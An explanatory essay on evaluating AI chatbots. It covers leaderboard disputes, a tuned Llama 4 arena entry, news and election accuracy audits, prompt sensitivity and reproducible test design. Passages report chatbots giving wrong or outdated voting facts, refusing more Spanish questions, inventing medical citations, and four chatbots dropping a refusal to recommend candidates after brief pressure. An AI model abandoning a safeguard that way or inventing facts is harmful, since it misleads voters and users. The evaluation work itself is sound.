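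Part of the argument about shares came from different definitions of an open model. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only models whose makers release everything, including the training materials. Singh and colleagues give a separate estimate of 29.7% for models that people can download but whose makers disclose less. Together, the two categories make up 38.5%, which is close to Arena's figure.

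To measure how much arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of arena data from none to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. The objection is sound, but the pattern is still worrying because a model that improves greatly on one kind of prompt and hardly at all on others has mostly learned that kind of prompt.

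The arena also retires models, which affects those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If the mix of prompts changes after a model disappears, its rating still reflects the old mix.

### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The arena entry was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Visitors noticed that it wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The arena's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. When they added the downloadable model, it ranked about 32nd.

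Visitors did prefer the experimental version, so this result required no falsified votes, and Meta had disclosed the version's name in small print. The error was to treat the rating as applying to "Llama 4 Maverick" in general, when further training for conversation had moved a model of the same name by about thirty places on the leaderboard. A rating applies only to the exact version tested, and Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that this was the version developers sold.

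### 2,709 answers about the news

An audit avoids this problem if the testers use the same product as the public. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran such an audit of answers about news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Between them, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

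The journalists checked each answer for five kinds of fault: inaccuracy, sources that did not support the answer, opinion presented as fact, a slant that the cited source did not have, and missing context that a reader needed. They rated each fault as absent, minor or significant. A significant fault was one that could materially mislead the reader. They judged every answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant gave it.

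At least one significant fault appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a fault of some size. The 45% is not a rate of false answers, because it includes sourcing faults, which were the most common problem, at 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotation, appeared in 20%. The rates for individual assistants depend heavily on which category of fault is counted.

| Assistant | Any significant fault | Sourcing | Facts, apart from quotations | Missing context |
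|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall because of its poor sourcing, but it had the fewest significant errors of fact. It often named a broadcaster without linking to anything, or linked to a page that did not contain the claim. It also misquoted people in 20% of its answers that included quotations. Readers who want to check answers have good reason to avoid such an assistant, but it would be wrong to call it the least accurate.

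The prompts may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each began with a request such as "Use Radio France sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treated their journalism. Few people would type this. An assistant that cannot find a suitable page may name the broadcaster anyway, and the journalist then records a fault that the request helped to cause. But many broadcasters lifted their usual blocks on AI companies during the test, which should have made the answers better than those the public normally gets.

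Thirty questions is a small sample, even with about 90 answers to each. The share of answers with a significant fault other than sourcing ranged from 9% for the question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for the one about the trade war. If the questions' rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the average has a standard error of 10/√30, or 1.8 points, roughly twice what 2,709 independent answers would give. The broadcasters picked questions on which most of them had published something, without regard to difficulty, so the sample wasn't random either. They also had to settle the list well in advance, which excluded most developing stories, on which assistants tend to do badly.

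The judges had an interest in the result, since the EBU wants broadcasters to have more control over how AI companies use their work and calls for this in the same publication. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but every journalist knew that a machine had written the answer. Each broadcaster's team then rechecked the significant faults its journalists had found, which removes false alarms but does not recover missed faults. The study did not include news summaries written by people, so we can't tell how the 45% compares with the rate a strict panel would have found in human work.

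### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC compared 237 answers from the new study with 362 from a smaller study it had run six months earlier. The share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37%. An approximate 95% interval for the fall is 6 to 22 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although repeated questions make the true interval wider. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of that improvement came from Gemini and Copilot.

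The rounds differed in other ways. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The second also had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably makes the improvement look larger. The BBC recorded 13 refusals in the first round and one in the second, so the assistants were now answering some questions they had previously declined, and those answers could be wrong.

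ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected the answers in May and June. By the time they published in October, OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5. More than a year after the answers were collected, in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure as evidence about AI news, although the products tested no longer existed in that form.

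### Seven chatbots before an election

A larger audit covered the November 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that by late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. They used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as prompts.

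In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated at least one wrong or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all subjects, including candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

The seven products averaged 13.9%, but their error rates varied widely. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven answered equally many questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The 13.9% is not the share of wrong answers that voters saw, because some of these products have far more users than others. If, say, 5% of voters' questions went to Claude, 5% to Copilot, 30% to ChatGPT and the rest to the other four, about 10% of the answers would have been wrong.

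In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish also produced a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Declining to answer can lower a product's error rate, as the factual question sets showed, but it doesn't give voters the deadline they need.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the findings on the eve of the vote, along with NPR's own test, which found that chatbots would also recommend candidates. According to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When NPR said that the voter was in a hurry and asked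 again, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent.

OpenAI objected that NPR had tried to provoke a particular answer and that most people do not use ChatGPT this way. NPR had shown only that a user could get four chatbots to drop a refusal within two or three prompts, not how often this happens. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) provides evidence on frequency from 250,000 conversations with Claude. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. If the whole sample was American, around 25 conversations asked for such advice. Anthropic did not say how many of those people got a list.

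### The developer interface and the app

Anthropic disputed the figure for Claude on other grounds. Part of the voting test had used the API, which lets programs send prompts directly to a model, and a company spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's replies through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

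Both positions are plausible. The app has its own system prompt and web search, and may show notices about where to find official information. A tester using the API controls most of this, and a test without web search would penalise a model for not knowing election rules that changed after its training. Anthropic had just updated the instructions on its website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice, a change that does not reach people who use the API. But the API is the only practical way to collect hundreds of thousands of answers, since typing the questions into an app would take years.

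In principle, a tester could easily settle the dispute by sending the same questions to the interface and the app on the same day and having someone grade the answers without knowing which source they came from. The strength of the evidence for calling the two "comparable" would depend on the number of questions. With 100 separate answers from each, and error rates of 33% through the interface and 20% in the app, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be only just distinguishable from chance. With 30 answers from each, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the tester would usually fail to detect the difference. Neither side gave these numbers in its public statements to NPR.

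If the nonprofit is wrong about the website, its result would not describe the product most voters know as Claude, but it would still hold for programs that other companies build on Claude through the interface without adding search or instructions of their own.

### What counts as an error

Audits of chatbots' answers about elections produced very different failure rates in 2026. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in May that, in a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. By a broader standard that also covered bias and the choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

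The chatbots may have improved between May and October, but much of the spread comes from the definitions. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct deadline for registering online but omits that the voter could also register in person on election day. The October test would presumably pass this answer because every stated fact is right. A test that counts incomplete answers as errors would reasonably fail it, because a voter who missed the online deadline might stay at home. Longer answers are less likely to be incomplete but contain more statements that can be wrong, so the choice of definition can also change which chatbot looks best.

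ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six models, notes that voting rules differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. This also makes answers about them hard to grade. A question like "when is the deadline to register" has no single answer unless it specifies a place, a date and a method. SimpleQA's writers would have rejected such a question, but the auditors have to keep it because this is how people ask. They must then decide whether a good answer gives one state's date, lists several or asks where the voter lives.

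Even real searches only approximate what people ask chatbots. Someone who types three words into a search engine may write ChatGPT a paragraph and ask follow-up questions, and neither the broadcasters nor Dewey Digital could see those conversations. The companies can, as Anthropic's count of 250,000 shows, but they choose what to publish. Outside auditors also cannot keep a product from changing. Microsoft told NPR that it had already improved Copilot's election answers, so anyone who repeated the October test in November would have been testing a changed product. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous measurement for the public's benefit. To separate changes in the products from changes in the test, such a programme would have to ask some of the same questions every time, keep the dated answers, and have the same people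 regrade a few old ones.

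## How to turn an impression into a reproducible test

Few people who try out a new model can recruit hundreds of journalists or collect a million votes, so most type in some prompts of their own and form an opinion. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies how people do this and introduces software that imitates them.

### What informal testers do

The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers from X and Reddit, nearly all technical, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. About three quarters tried tasks from their own work and 65% compared the outputs of different models, but only 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed. Half improvised their prompts each time and only 10% had a consistent set, so most could not compare a new model with an older one on the same prompts. 86% had come across a model that felt much better or worse than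 its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose fit with their own work. Volunteers for such a survey are probably keener to test models than most users, so the 82% is not an estimate for the public.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 published comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They found that testers differ in what they test, such as the kind of task, the amount of background in the prompt and how vague the prompt is. Testers also differ in how they judge, for example by clarity, tone or how tiring an answer is to read. Two people who disagree about a model may have used different prompts, or judged similar answers by different standards. Readers of a published vibe check can tell which only if it includes both the prompts and the standards.

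### Personalised prompts that reversed a ranking

The software starts from a short description of a user, which a language model turns into a profile of how that person asks for things and what they value in an answer. It then rewrites standard programming problems to suit the profile. Two models solve each problem, and model judges compare the solutions from the user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone. If only one solution passes the problem's automatic tests, it wins regardless of style.

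The main experiment compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on 100 Python problems. The researchers invented four users. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won.

| Simulated user | Original problems | Neutral rewording | Personalised problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
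| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Most of these verdicts were about style. Both models passed the tests on about 94% of the original problems and 86% of the beginner's versions. By default, GPT-5.1 gave short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor, which the judges thought a beginner would prefer. When the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 gave them too. The original problems had therefore measured each model's default style rather than how well it could teach a beginner.

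Real beginners may not ask that way, however. One original problem is a single sentence, but the beginner's version runs to more than 150 words, with requests for a recap and small experiments to try. When the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple", GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 16%. When they used a profile built from an actual beginner's Reddit posts, the rate rose from 4% to 68% on 25 problems.

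GPT-5.1 may have benefited from having written the personalised prompts itself. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, GPT-5.1 won only 40% of the beginner's comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that a change of judges caused the drop, because GPT-5.1 was one of three judges in the main experiment but did not judge this one. The change of judges can't explain the whole drop. On the prompts GPT-5.1 wrote, the three judges gave it an average of 77%, and the Qwen judge alone gave it 72%. Even if GPT-5.1 voted for itself every time, GPT-OSS-20B must have given it at least 59%. The two judges other than GPT-5.1 therefore averaged at least 65%, well above 40%, so the choice of prompt writer also mattered.

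The weakest part of the evidence is the check against human judgement. Six graduate students compared 32 pairs of answers. On the original problems they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time, although the researchers had left out pairs on which the judges disagreed too much. On the eight personalised pairs, the students agreed with the judges 50% of the time and with each other 40% of the time. Some admitted to skimming the longer answers. The experiment shows that model judges can reverse a ranking when the prompts change, but it doesn't show that people would. It also covers only programming, where automatic tests can determine whether an answer works.

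### Naming a difference in style

*VibeCheck*, an earlier system by Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), tries to identify the qualities behind such impressions. GPT-4o reads pairs of outputs from two models and proposes ways they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two model judges then score each pair on each proposed difference. For friendliness, the score is 1 if model A's output is friendlier, −1 if B's is and 0 if they are equal. If A is friendlier in half the pairs and B in a fifth, the average is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. The system discards a difference if the average is close to zero or the two judges hardly agree about it.

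On votes from Chatbot Arena, the remaining differences were 80% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer, but only 61% accurate at predicting which answer the voter preferred. People can therefore recognise a model's style without caring much about it. In another trial, the system compared ChatGPT's answers with those of human experts and found most of the differences that human readers had listed, but missed their observation that ChatGPT may make up facts. A tool like this can help a tester put a vague feeling into words, but the tester still has to check the result on new outputs and check facts separately.

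### How much the wording matters

A test that uses one wording of a prompt may be a poor guide to results with any other. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of 53 tasks, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B changed by 76 points. Formatting could also reverse the ranking of two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least that much in a different format.

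Rewording the instructions had similar effects. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that paraphrases changed both scores and rankings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) says that study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test items, and also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many researchers never had the model write out its answer to a multiple-choice question. They used a program that compared how probable each permitted answer, such as "A" or "B", was as the next piece of text, and took the most probable. If the model was about to begin with "The answer is", those probabilities may not reliably predict the letter it would have chosen. Other programs look for the answer in a fixed format and mark anything else as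 wrong.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under the old scoring, the small model Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25%, equivalent to guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a model judge compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a model judge is not always necessary.

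An average score can stay stable even when individual answers change. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, the wording changed whether the answer was right. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they matter to someone who asks a question once, and they are why two people can report opposite results for what seems to be the same prompt.

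Newer models have this problem too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The table shows how many points each model lost, on average, under the most harmful alteration of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, and missing, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
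| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Careless typing hurt performance more than rewording did, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier and easier. Reporting the worst alteration in each group also makes the models look more fragile than they would be under a typical one. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but that count includes cases where only two closely matched models swapped places. They ran each version once, so some of the changes may be random.

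Both sides are partly right. Bad scoring probably caused much of the largest swings of 2023 and 2024, but smaller effects remain with better scoring. A tester therefore has to vary the wording and also read some of the answers marked wrong.

### From a claim to a set of prompts

To turn an impression into a test, the tester first writes down a claim and a result that would refute it. "Model A is funnier" can be defended after any result, so the tester could replace it with "Readers choose A's story over B's at least 60% of the time" and agree to give up that claim if the upper limit of the 95% interval is below 60%. The tester should set the 60% threshold based on how large a difference would matter to someone picking a model.

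The tester next defines the population of prompts that the claim is about, such as adult chatbot users' requests for funny stories, and samples from it at random. The tester has to set any rule for excluding prompts before seeing the outputs, because afterward it is too easy to find a reason why a prompt that gave an awkward result was unfair.

The sample should exclude the prompt that started the investigation, because somebody noticed it for its striking output. In a test of 20 prompts, including one such failure can raise the failure rate by up to five percentage points. The tester can keep the prompt as an illustration and look for the same behaviour with other prompts, as Castillo did by testing other animals on other vehicles.

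Prompts used to try out instructions and settings also have to stay out of the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five prompts for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A final test of 200 prompts would then require 667 to 1,000 prompts in total. The network offers these percentages only as a starting point. A tester who uses default settings without tuning needs just a few extra prompts to check that everything works.

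Before the final run, the tester fixes the exact model version, the app or programming interface, the system prompt, the effort level, whether the model can use search, and the number of samples. The tester also fixes which company hosts the model, because some hosts serve a compressed version that performs worse. If the test is meant to support a claim about capability, the tester gives every model the same limit on elicitation, the work of finding prompts that bring out its best performance. The limit might be two hours and twenty trial prompts per model.

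How to vary the wording of prompts depends on the claim being tested. *State of What Art?* recommends averaging results over many wordings to measure how robust a model is, and comparing models' results on their best wordings when choosing one to build a product on. For typical performance, the most efficient method is to word each topic differently, with typing errors in some prompts, and give both models the same prompts. Writing ten versions of a few topics would bring back the problem of clustered prompts.

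### How many comparisons to plan

Suppose readers choose A's output with probability p, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this preference with the usual 5% threshold. The number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For p = 0.6, the formula gives (1.392/0.1)², or 194.

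| True preference for A | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Comparisons are fully independent only if each has a new prompt and a new reader. If every reader judges ten pairs, and two verdicts by the same reader correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the tester needs 369 comparisons to detect a 60% preference. With five pairs per reader, 272 are enough. Generating another pair of stories costs almost nothing compared with a reader's time, so it usually makes sense to give each reader new stories.

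### Judging and analysis

To hide which model wrote each output, the tester has to remove the models' names and every other clue that a program can remove, such as opening remarks and unusual formatting, and randomise which output comes first. Judges may still recognise a model's style, so the tester can ask them to guess which model wrote each output after they vote, and check whether those who guessed correctly voted differently.

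A scoring guide defines what counts as a success, with examples from the trial outputs. Two people then score the same outputs separately. If they agree on a share a of the outputs, and would agree on a share e by chance, Cohen's kappa is (a − e)/(1 − e). If each marks 90% of references as real, they would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Low agreement usually means the guide is unclear when the judgments are about facts, although it may just reflect taste when they are about humour. If the guide is unclear, the tester should revise it and measure agreement again on different outputs. If a model does the judging, people need to check a random sample of its verdicts from the final test, including the long and difficult outputs.

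Bean and colleagues also recommend sorting the failures by cause, which would expose the kind of rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised.

The tester should write down the analysis plan before collecting any results, and ideally post it publicly with a date. The plan should cover how to handle ties, refusals and missing answers, and when to stop. If there is no real preference, a tester who checks the results after every 20 comparisons and stops at the first significant result still has a nearly one in five chance of finding a preference within 200 comparisons. For larger tests with many models, NIST has tried a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with the models' accuracy. On data from 22 leading models, this approach often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

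Keeping some prompts secret protects later tests from contamination, but conflicts with publishing everything. A reasonable compromise is to split the prompts at random, publish every output for one part, and report only the scores for the other. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. For the public part, Bean and colleagues suggest adding a canary string, a unique run of characters that helps developers find and remove the test from their training data.

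### Does model A write funnier stories?

Suppose someone asks two models, A and B, for a funny story about a wedding caterer, laughs at A's, and posts both. The claim to test is that readers find A's stories funnier than B's in at least 60% of comparisons, the threshold the tester sets for a difference that matters.

The tester recruits 200 adults who have used a chatbot. Before reading anything, each one types a request for a funny story on any subject, in their own words, so the 200 prompts vary naturally in wording and spelling. The tester adds the same instruction to every prompt, asking for about 400 words, so that length does not decide the vote. Both models answer each prompt once with default settings. A program removes the formatting and any introduction, then shows the two stories in random order to a different participant, who chooses the funnier one. A refusal counts as a loss,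 and if both models refuse, each gets half a win.

Participants also rate each story as not funny, slightly funny or very funny, because choosing A over B doesn't show whether A is funny or just less dull.

| Wins for A out of 200 | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 53% to 67% | Readers prefer A, though possibly by less than 60% |
| 110 | 48% to 62% | Undecided |
| 100 | 43% to 57% | A does not have a 60% preference |

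If reading a pair takes five minutes and participants earn $15 an hour, the readings cost about $250. The result would apply to short stories at default settings. Testing whether A can write the funnier story with a skilled prompter's help would require a different design, in which prompters get equal time with each model and choose its best story.

### Does it invent citations in medical answers?

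Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and finds that one of the five references in the answer does not exist. A tester wants to know whether more than one answer in twenty contains a nonexistent reference.

The prompts could come from questions clinicians sent to a hospital library last year, with personal details removed and a request for references added. The tester draws 300 at random and enters each one in a new conversation in the app the doctor used, with the same search setting. The tester reports results for common and rare diseases separately, as well as a total, because a model has probably seen fewer papers about a rare disease.

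"Invented" needs a careful definition, since a made-up reference often combines real authors and a real journal with a title that nobody ever published.

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Real | The details lead to one publication |
| Real with errors | The reference clearly means one publication, but has a wrong year, page or author |
| Invented | Neither two databases nor the journal's own archive has a publication with this title or a close variant |
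| Unresolved | Databases cover this kind of source poorly, as with old books and hospital leaflets |

Whether a real paper supports the statement next to it is a separate question that needs a medically trained reader.

Software can look up most of the roughly 1,500 references, leaving people to check the ones it can't find. The checkers' mistakes could easily decide the result. If a checker fails to find 2% of real references, and every answer has five, then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of answers with only real references will seem to contain an invented one, so even a flawless model would fail the test. A second person therefore has to search again for every reference marked as invented. The tester can also mix in 100 references from published reviews and 100 made-up ones, without telling the checkers, to measure how often they reject real references and accept invented ones.

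The unit of analysis is the answer, because references in the same answer are not independent. If 27 of 300 answers contain an invented reference, the 95% interval is about 6% to 13%, which supports the claim. If six do, the interval is about 1% to 4%, which refutes it. Fifteen would be inconclusive. Comparing two models takes more data. To distinguish a 10% rate from a 5% rate with 80% power, the tester would need about 435 answers from each model if the models answered different questions, and probably fewer if they answered the same ones.

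A model that gives no references can't invent any, so the report should include the share of answers without references and the average number of real references per answer, just as a factual test should report abstentions.

### With little money

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. The best are those that require almost no resources and remove large biases. A tester working alone can write down the claim, use new prompts, take the first output for each, hide the models' names, record the version and settings, and count every result. A short script or a friend can shuffle the outputs. Varying the wording also requires no extra resources if each prompt is worded differently.

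Paid readers, repeated samples, tuned prompts and a secret question set can be added later. A model judge can also be added later, because one that nobody has checked may produce thousands of verdicts without making the result more reliable. For the medical test, carefully checking the references in 30 answers by hand would be a better use of a weekend.

Such a test can detect only large differences. With 20 blind comparisons, A needs at least 15 wins to pass the 5% threshold. If the true preference for A is 80%, A will pass about 80% of the time, but if it is 60%, A will pass only about 13% of the time. A result of 12 to 8 should therefore be reported as undecided. With one judge, the test also measures one person's taste, which is enough for somebody choosing a model for their own use.
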